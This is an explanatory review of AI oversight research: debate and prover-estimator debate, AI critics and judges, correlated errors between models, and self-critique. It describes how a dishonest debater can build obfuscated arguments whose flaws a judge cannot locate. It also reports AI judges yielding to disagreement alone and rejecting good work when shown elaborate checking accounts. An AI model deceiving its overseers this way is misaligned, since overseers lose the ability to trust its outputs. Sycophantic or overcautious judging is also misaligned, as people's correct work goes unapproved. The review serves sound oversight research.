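Longer debates gave the judges little extra help. In the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Error rates were 9.2%, 20.0% and 11.3% with only the opening statement, compared with 8.3%, 19.3% and 12.1% with the full debate. For the Gemini models, one critique and a verdict cost about $0.13 per puzzle, while a full debate cost about $0.49.

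Adding arguments in favour of an answer gave the judges little or no help. With two consultants, each defending its own answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.72. The weaker Qwen3-4B judge's score fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

A defender can still be worth having. In the COVID-19 debates, judges often gave way to a lone opponent, and a defender protected many correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with an answer, and mostly did when it was right, so there were fewer false objections to defend against. Their judges could also test the objections against the problem itself.

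### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate was supposed to produce claims that are easy to test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. An opposing system says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which uses a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

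Adversarial critique works only if the critic knows where the fault is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find. They called these obfuscated arguments and encountered them in debates between people about physics problems.

A small example uses whole numbers. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it exactly. It is enough to check possible divisors up to 89, because if a number this size has any factors, at least one of them is no larger than that. The argument then has two steps:

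- No number from 2 to 50 divides 8,051.
- No number from 51 to 89 divides 8,051.

The second step is false, because 83 times 97 is 8,051. The critic can find a factor of a number this small and point to the bad step. If the number were hundreds of digits long, a quick test could still show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The critic would know that the argument was wrong somewhere without being able to say which step to reject. Splitting the steps into narrower ranges wouldn't help, since almost every range the judge checked would turn out to be free of factors.

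The judge can't side with a critic just because they report a hidden flaw, since a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side calls reliable and the other says probably contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano expected that an honest debater could win the argument about primes by explaining why factors are hard to find. They saw no similar solution for the physics debates. There, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of each small claim before trusting the whole honest argument, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

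Checking steps at random works poorly when one flaw is enough to ruin the argument. If 1 step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 of them finds it 2% of the time. Random checks work much better when many steps must be wrong for the argument to fail. If it takes at least 100 wrong steps out of 1,000, checking 20 steps of a failed argument would expose an error about 88% of the time.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

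Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a way to reward a critic that suspects a flaw but can't locate it. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims. A second, the estimator, takes the critic's place and states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover divides that claim further, and the two systems repeat the process until they reach a claim a person can judge directly.

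Suppose all ten claims in the argument must be true for it to hold. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false but cannot identify which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover chooses one claim and disputes the 90% as too low. If a person then finds the claim true, the prover gains 0.1, the difference between 100% and 90%; if the person finds it false, the prover loses 0.9.

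| The argument | Chance that the chosen claim is true | Prover's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden flaw, which the prover can't locate either | 90% | (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0 |
| No flaw | 100% | 0.1 |

A prover gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, but with a sound argument it can prove the estimator wrong every time. The estimator can therefore do its job without finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In the full protocol, the prover also receives a reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer. Rewards grow from round to round so that an estimator caught in a late round can't end up with a net gain from its earlier bluffs.

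The method works best for arguments that don't depend on every claim. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$. A lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In the example above, $\rho$ is 10 because a 10% doubt about each of the ten claims can be enough to overturn the conclusion. Now suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug because 8 of 12 found that it works. An opponent would have to discredit 2 of those 8 studies, or 25%, to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. To cast doubt on the whole conclusion, a dishonest estimator must assign at least a 25% doubt to some of the studies, which gives an honest prover a larger error to expose.

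If the argument has $d$ levels of division, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect to earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on nearly every question that meets their conditions. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that answers correctly with probability $a$ earns on average no more than

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. The rewards therefore favour right answers, but the difference can be small. With a $\rho$ of 4 and two levels, the honest prover is sure of only 1/64.

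The result holds only if the prover can answer every claim in at least one stable version of its argument. Each round can contain only a few claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, even if both systems have identified it as correct. Many mathematical proofs may fall into this group, and the researchers suggest having a computer check those parts instead.

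For confident errors, the most important assumption is that the person is right about the small claim at the end. Someone who is confidently wrong about it would reward the wrong side, and the researchers list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. They have proved theorems about the protocol but have not tested it on language models. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the mistake.

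### Evidence, explanations and accounts of checking

When evaluators can't check everything, the form of the help affects how much they rely on it. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose AI rater missed many errors in the sentences it was sure about, also gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and the evidence it had found. Evaluators given only evidence have to decide for themselves what follows from it, whereas they can accept a verdict with a fluent explanation without looking at the evidence.

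AI judges can also rely too much on explanations. In Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, adding the proposer's defence of its answer raised the share of cases in which Opus 4.5 approved a wrong answer from 16.0% to 27.7%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose from 13.3% to 18.3%. Both judges also rejected far fewer right answers. The explanations described a rule for the puzzle, which made right answers easier to recognise but led the judges to check wrong answers against the proposer's mistaken rule.

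An account of how carefully someone has checked the work can have the opposite effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The recommended restaurant either met all the requirements or failed one, and when it failed, a customer review on screen always showed the failure. Every model judged each recommendation under four conditions: with no account of the assistant's checks, with a short summary, with a detailed list of steps and with a longer list. The longest list included a claim that the assistant had verified the requirement that a bad recommendation failed.

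The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they saw. But they also rejected 60% of the good ones when given the most detailed account, up from 39% with no account. In about 60% of these false rejections, the model wrote that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described.

The researchers then labelled each review with the restaurant's name. That complaint disappeared, and the models rejected fewer good recommendations. But a detailed account of checking still made things worse for three of the models.

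| Model | Good recommendations rejected, no labels | Good recommendations rejected, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |

Each cell gives the result with no account, then with the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. In many of the false rejections that remained after labelling, the models treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed. An evaluator who responds to uncheckable claims in this way will miss few errors but reject much good work. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the work is flawed, the more detailed accounts are worth having only when a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

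Qwen3-Next-80B was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so its confidence scores gave no useful warning of the false rejections. Gemma 3 27B was about 16 points less confident in its false rejections, so a developer could at least send its least confident verdicts to someone else.

All these errors were visible on screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detailed account could hide a subtler error. It does suggest that when evaluators have little time, critics should attach each piece of evidence to the claim it concerns and leave out assurances about how thoroughly they have checked.

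### Yielding to disagreement

Some AI judges change their verdicts because someone disagrees with them, whatever the reasons given. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with a stated view.

The Qwen3-4B judge behaved much like this when it read a full debate instead of the critic's opening statement alone. The extra speeches changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and only 28 in the other direction. Rejections of right answers fell from 11.4% of all cases to 7.5%, but approvals of wrong answers rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. Its overall error rate hardly changed, so the speeches had not made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, the minority judges in Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

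Developers could measure this tendency by sometimes replacing the critique with a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", on answers they already know to be right or wrong. If a judge corrects as many errors after the bare challenge as after a detailed critique, the detail did not cause the corrections. The number of right answers the judge gives up after the bare challenge would show how much pressure alone changes its verdicts.

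## What if the critic has the same blind spot as the evaluator?

A critic can't help with errors that it misses along with the evaluator. AI models share many errors with one another, even when different companies built them. They seem to share fewer with people, though the evidence for that is weaker. If neither the critic nor the evaluator thought to look in the right place, a different instruction may be enough to expose the error, but if neither knows the relevant fact, someone has to supply it.

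### Errors that survive the evaluator's own checks

An evaluator's confident errors are the ones its own checks missed, like the bug in the "/safedir" code, so a critic that checks in the same way will miss them too.

A critic's overall catch rate can therefore be misleading, because it includes errors that the evaluator would have noticed or doubted anyway. Developers need to know the critic's catch rate on errors the evaluator missed. Two earlier results suggest that this rate varies widely. Three LLM judges repeated JEV's most confident errors in 96% of their verdicts, whereas OpenAI's critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of the cases where a classifier was most confidently wrong. One difference is that the three judges answered the same question as JEV, while the critics were told to look for problems.

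A critic trained on an evaluator's ratings can acquire the evaluator's blind spot, because it is not rewarded for pointing out flaws the evaluator doesn't recognise. Training CriticGPT on deliberately planted bugs reduced this problem, but only for the kinds of bug people thought to plant.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from models trained to answer questions, not to criticise. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models had differed more at the start. This suggests that a model can keep knowledge its supervisor lacks instead of copying the supervisor's errors. But a critic that starts out very similar to the evaluator has little knowledge that the evaluator lacks.

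### Calculating the joint miss rate

Suppose the evaluator misses a share $m_1$ of all errors and the critic misses a share $m_2$. Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if their misses were unrelated, and the second is the extra share they both miss because their blind spots overlap. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, the first term is 4% and the square root is 16%.

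| Correlation between misses ($\varphi$) | Errors that both miss | Share of the evaluator's misses that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The critic catches 80% of all errors in every row, yet its value to this evaluator ranges from very high to nothing.

A critic that misses fewer errors than the evaluator must catch some of the errors the evaluator misses. If the evaluator misses 20% of errors and the critic misses 10%, the critic must catch at least half of the evaluator's misses. But a less accurate critic can be more useful if its misses overlap less with the evaluator's. With the same evaluator, a critic that misses 20% of errors catches 64% of the evaluator's misses if the correlation between their misses is 0.2, while a critic that misses only 10% catches 60% if the correlation is 0.5.

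Researchers have measured how strongly LLM judges' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found an average of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If the evaluator and critic each missed 20% of errors, these *SynthAVE* correlations imply that a critic from the evaluator's family would catch about 38% of the evaluator's misses, and a critic from another family about 53%. This estimate is rough because the judges were labelling items rather than looking for flaws.

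### Do different AI models make different errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

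These figures don't show how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of $\varphi$. But they matter for a critic that checks an answer by working out its own. If the critic arrives at the same wrong answer as the evaluator, it has no reason to object. A different wrong answer will still lead it to object, and someone may then look at the question again.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

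Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted the errors it shared with them. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. An AI evaluator could reject a better critic's valid objection for the same reason.

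Comparing models fairly requires an allowance for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. The standard measure, which Goel and colleagues build on, is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each 90% accurate, the expected share is 82%. If the observed share is 91%, $k$ is 0.5. The researchers' own version also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

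They then had nine AI judges, all released in 2024, grade written answers to difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

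Both studies found that more capable models made more similar errors. Newer models still have this problem. In Hossain and colleagues' 2026 study, the three leading models shared errors far more often than chance would predict. In that study's panel of ten open-weight judges, changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Using a different company's model as the critic may reduce the overlap, but a developer would have to measure by how much.

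### A second review from a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested whether a review by a different model finds more planted errors than a second review by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Claude in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

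The main comparison used one review of each piece by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, without showing either model the original request.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 found 43% of all 150 errors, but only 31% of the 94 that Claude had missed. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 ($\varphi$) between the two models' misses. GPT-5.4's overall catch rate doesn't show this overlap, though it still caught nearly a third of the errors Claude missed.

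Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The second Claude review added 8 errors to the 56 found by the first, whereas GPT-5.4 added 29. But Claude's three runs varied greatly, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, while GPT-5.4 found 64. The second Claude review was therefore weaker than the GPT-5.4 review, as well as more similar to the first.

A fairer test of whether using a different model helps is to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Song accepts that the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, performed no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which suggests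 that using a different model isn't enough by itself.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. An automated keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers to gaps or biases in those models' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in Claude's work did not exist.

Song worked alone and used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, without checking the matches by hand. The program could credit a reviewer who pointed to the right line but didn't identify the error. It also compared words in the comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, and Claude wrote 20 of its first 30 reviews in English. Claude may therefore have found errors it wasn't credited for, which would make the mixed pair look better by comparison.

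### Do people and AI critics miss the same things?

Peer review offers some of the best evidence on how AI critics compare with people. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could each make up to five per paper.

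The researchers paired each criticism with those that other reviewers had made of the same paper. Criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer and 3.4% for two human reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human reviewer raised 26%.

Adding more AI reviewers brought smaller gains. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of a human reviewer's points. If each had independently raised 27%, the total would have been about 61%. Three AI models are therefore a poor substitute for a mixed group of three critics.

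About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms made a point that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. So about a fifth of all the AI criticisms were both correct and missing from the human reviews. If we count only those that the scientists also considered highly significant and well supported, the share falls to about an eighth, which is still a useful number of problems for experts to have missed or left out.

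These figures measure overlap in what reviewers wrote, not in what they missed. An AI limited to five criticisms may have noticed a sixth problem, and a person may have left out a flaw that seemed too small to mention. GPT-5.4 classified which criticisms matched, with 92.7% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. Nobody recorded how confident the human reviewers were that they had found everything important.

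Medicine has more direct comparisons because doctors and AI models can diagnose the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zöller and colleagues gave doctors and LLMs the same 2,133 written cases. As in the peer-review study, the models' errors differed more from the doctors' errors than from one another's.

People and machines still share errors on cases that are difficult for both. Amoei and colleagues cite breast-screening research in which AI also struggled with the lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. A different critic can't remove this kind of overlap if the evidence itself is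 ambiguous.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how much its doctors' errors overlap with an AI model's before adopting the model. Doctors would record their diagnosis without seeing the model's, the model would work from the same information, and the hospital would check both against a reference. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, or about half as many.

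The same numbers look better for someone who wants a critic. The doctor is wrong in 95 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them, or 84%. The correlation $\varphi$ is only about 0.10. The researchers suggest, as one possible rule, that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. In this example, the rule would reject a critic that could correct most of the doctor's errors. The researchers know of no published breakdown of this kind for unaided doctors and an LLM on a hospital's own cases.

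Overlap can also grow once the doctor and the model see each other's answers. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Amoei and colleagues describe, a model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. That analysis covered only 58 cases, but it suggests that a critic should record its own answer before reading the evaluator's.

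Some of the overlap may come from training on text that people wrote. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by people and three AI models on the prediction website Metaculus. Before ChatGPT's launch, people tended to overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. But this figure is based on five subject areas and could be due to chance. The resemblance also disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

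### Noticing a flaw and approving it anyway

In some cases an AI critic notices the relevant detail but treats it as a strength. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found this in *Tampered ML*, when they tested whether models can recognise badly designed experiments. They took 1,858 descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one flaw added. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. A model received credit only if it chose the sounder design whichever version came first, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs.

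Models often preferred the flawed version because it seemed more specific, more open about its methods or closer to standard practice. In one example, the added flaw was that the image captions revealed some of the information the experiment was meant to withhold. The model noticed this but called it minor, and preferred the flawed version because it disclosed the procedure. In another, the model chose the flawed design because it followed common practice in the field.

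An evaluator and a critic that both treat detail as a sign of care will tend to approve the same flawed work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from three different companies, but all three got the same 290 pairs wrong. On average, each got about 31% of the pairs wrong, so if their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong on no more than about 53. Some of these 290 failures were due to errors in the benchmark. Human reviewers confirmed the flaw in only 52 of 79 pairs that all three models got wrong, compared with 38 of 41 that all three got right.

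Changing the question exposed many of the missed flaws. On 896 difficult pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw and asked them to find it. Naming the type of flaw helped even more. Both models also did better when they first read a separate review of each design, without any hint that someone had tampered with one.

This is encouraging for adversarial critique, since a critic's task is to look for faults. But the experiment always included a fault. A critic given the same instruction may invent one in sound work, and the benchmark didn't test for that. The benchmark also let models compare two almost identical designs, which evaluators can rarely do. When models scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the sound one a higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

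### Blind spots of attention

An evaluator with a blind spot of attention could recognise the error but doesn't look for it. The "/safedir" rater probably knows that two folder names can begin with the same characters, and would see the bug at once if someone suggested the fourth path. Someone who has never heard of symbolic links has a blind spot of knowledge, and could study the code all day without realising that a link inside the folder might lead to a file outside it.

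Researchers can ask an evaluator a broader or more direct question to find out whether it missed an error because it couldn't detect it or because the original question was too narrow. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) did this with 64 written descriptions of medical scans. Each mentioned a lump in the lung and a second, more urgent problem, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the urgent problem. When asked for a detailed assessment of the lump, GPT-4o reported the urgent problem in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

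Shin hadn't forbidden the models to mention anything beyond what he asked for, and we would expect a radiologist to report a life-threatening finding. Human experts also overlook things when they concentrate on a task. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for lumps failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. An evaluator with a narrow marking scheme may be just as likely to miss a serious fault that the scheme doesn't cover.

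In a smaller test, Shin added a critic. GPT-4o-mini assessed the lump in 24 cases and never mentioned the urgent problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each assessment alongside the original description, with instructions to flag any missing critical finding. It flagged the urgent problem in all 24 cases. On 24 further cases with no second problem, it raised three false alerts, but it didn't invent any urgent findings. In one alert it disputed the follow-up recommended for the lump, and in the other two it flagged less important statements that the assessment had left out.

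Sonnet 4.6 missed the urgent problem in about half of the cases when asked to assess the lump, while GPT-4o-mini could report such problems when asked for everything significant. So the critic seems to have succeeded more because of the question it was asked than because of any difference between the models. If so, a critic doesn't always need to be more capable than the evaluator, or even a different model, to correct a blind spot in attention.

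The test was easy because the descriptions stated the urgent problem in words, so the critic didn't have to detect it in an image. Shin worked alone, used two AI judges to score the responses, and calls the test a demonstration. It had only 24 cases of each kind, so the true rates of missed findings and false alerts could be considerably higher than the measured rates.

Human reviewers can have blind spots simply because they lack time. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, one of the AI reviewers' most common strengths was that they read the code submitted with a paper. One scientist admitted they didn't regularly do this because it took too long. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. One AI reviewer had criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN keep within their collaboration. In these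 respects, the human and AI reviewers could make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Blind spots of knowledge

Asking a critic to look harder doesn't help if the critic lacks the fact it needs. Zietsman (2026) wrote five short functions, each with a bug that broke a rule from a specialised field such as aviation or medical coding. Four AI reviewers (two running on Claude models, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemini) examined each function five times without seeing the rule.

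All four reviewers missed the medical bug every time. In the American system of diagnosis codes, a code for an external cause of injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis, but the function allowed it. Nothing in the code looked wrong, and none of the 20 reviews mentioned the rule.

Another function calculated how much spare fuel an aircraft should carry. Jets need enough for 30 minutes and piston aircraft enough for 45, but the function had swapped the two numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the swapped values as the official rule in all five reviews and declared the code correct. Gemini caught the error every time. A developer who used Claude as the evaluator and Gemini as the critic could have corrected the error, but only by looking up the rule, because the two reviews would have given conflicting versions of it.

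Running the code doesn't necessarily reveal such bugs. The fuel function runs without errors and returns a plausible number, so the person testing it has to know what the number should be. Zietsman used executable specifications, which are written examples of correct program behavior that a computer can check automatically. An example might be that a jet must carry a 30-minute reserve. These checks caught all five bugs.

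The comparison favoured the specifications, because their author knew where the bugs were and wrote a check for each. An ordinary specification might not cover the case that matters. The experiment was also very small, and Zietsman was arguing for specifications from the start. An earlier experiment suggests a simpler remedy. Some of its function descriptions accidentally stated the relevant rule, so the reviewer could compare the rule with the code. Zietsman had to remove these statements to test what the reviewer knew on its own. Giving the critic the relevant rulebook may therefore expose some of the same errors as a formal specification, provided someone knows which rulebook to supply.

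A check has to draw on something other than the evaluator's memory. An evaluator who wrongly believes that jets need a 45-minute fuel reserve would write a test that approves the faulty function and rejects a correct one. The missing fact can come from a published regulation, a specialist in the field or, in medicine, a later test result that neither the doctor nor the model had at the time.

Disagreement between critics can show which facts to look up, as it would have with the fuel rule. It would not have helped with the diagnosis codes, because all four reviewers missed the error. To catch that error, a hospital would have to check every record against the coding rules, including those nobody had objected to.

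## Can a model's critique of its own work reveal errors it is sure of?

A model can find some of its own errors, mostly slips that it already has the knowledge to correct. Self-critique is the cheapest form of adversarial critique because it requires no second model or human reviewer, but it also uses the critic that has the most in common with the evaluator.

The argument for self-critique is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking whether 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. A language model also writes its answer piece by piece, so it may commit to a step before the consequences are clear. Reviewing the answer lets it read the whole thing.

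Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* that a model aware of a flaw would not have produced it. The model may miss an error during review for the same reason it missed it during writing, such as a false belief about aircraft fuel reserves.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. A single model learned both tasks from human examples, so the critic had access to the same information as the summariser. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

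The researchers asked paid labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some labellers also saw eight critiques written by the model. The summaries came from the same model, from people writing honestly, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

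Labellers may have accepted some bad critiques. The misleading summaries allowed a check, because their writers knew where the flaw was. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, and 73% of those reported without them. Labellers reported more flaws with critiques, so these shares imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

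Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions. The researchers had told labellers to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by covering passages the labellers skipped. The model could also critique summaries it was confident in, because it had to write a critique even of a perfect summary, and the labellers decided which critiques to use.

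### Producing, recognising and explaining errors

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models produce answers, recognise flaws in them and explain those flaws. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a passage. Choosing one at random shows how good the model's summaries are on average. Having the model choose the one it rates less likely to have a flaw shows how well it recognises flaws. Having the model critique both, and a person choose the one with the less serious valid criticism, shows how well the model explains flaws.

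Both methods generally beat a random choice, so the models had useful information about flaws in their own work. For summaries, however, choosing by the models' probabilities worked better than choosing by their critiques, and this gap was about the same in small and large models. Probabilities also did better on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues suggest that models may detect problems that their critiques leave out, but also point out that a model might judge a summary by its style without detecting any particular flaw.

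The gap matters less for confident errors than it seems to. A model that rates a summary as probably flawed isn't confident in it, so a check triggered by doubt would already catch the problem. When a model is confident in an error, it also fails to recognize the flaw. A critique can then help only if searching for a fault reveals something the model's overall estimate missed, as happened when CriticGPT described bugs that a classifier had failed to detect.

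Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, but their summaries were also harder to fault. Labellers found no flaw in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'. More of the stronger models' summaries may have had no errors, so the difference doesn't by itself show that labellers missed more errors in them. But a summary in which labellers found no flaw may still have one. In the assistance experiment, labellers found no flaw in 46% of the model's summaries when working alone and in 22% when given critiques, so the result depends heavily on how they look for flaws.

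There is better evidence that the remaining flaws became subtler. Even among summaries in which labellers had found a flaw, critics had more trouble critiquing those from larger models. The models still got better at criticising their own summaries faster than those summaries became harder to fault, although Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect that trend to last.

The largest models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries if they wrote several critiques and kept the one they rated most helpful. But rewriting a summary several times without critiques and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well.

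### Self-correction without outside information

In the summary experiments, people decided which criticisms to accept. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) left that decision to the model. It answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its context. The table shows the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

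| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct labels to guide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing their own answers made both models less accurate unless the researchers used the correct labels to stop the process once an answer was right. With the labels, the models retried only wrong answers and could not change right ones. Some earlier claims that models could correct themselves had relied on labels in this way.

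GPT-4 had got only 9 of 200 maths problems wrong, so reviewing its answers could not help much. In the first review, it changed at least 8 of its 191 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the other drops were only a few questions and could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's large drop on common-sense questions was not. The wrong options in that test often seem somewhat relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

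Several copies of a model did no better by criticising one another. When three copies of GPT-3.5 discussed the mathematics problems over two rounds, they wrote nine responses in total and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

These studies didn't sort errors by the model's confidence. Luo and colleagues came closer by sampling many answers to the same question and comparing how often the two most common ones appeared. By this measure, a model that nearly always gives the same answer is certain, even if the answer is wrong. Models were less accurate at judging answers to questions they were uncertain about.

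That probably doesn't help with confident errors. When a model nearly always gets a question right, an occasional wrong answer is easy to spot because it conflicts with the usual one. A confident error is the model's usual answer, so it doesn't create that conflict.

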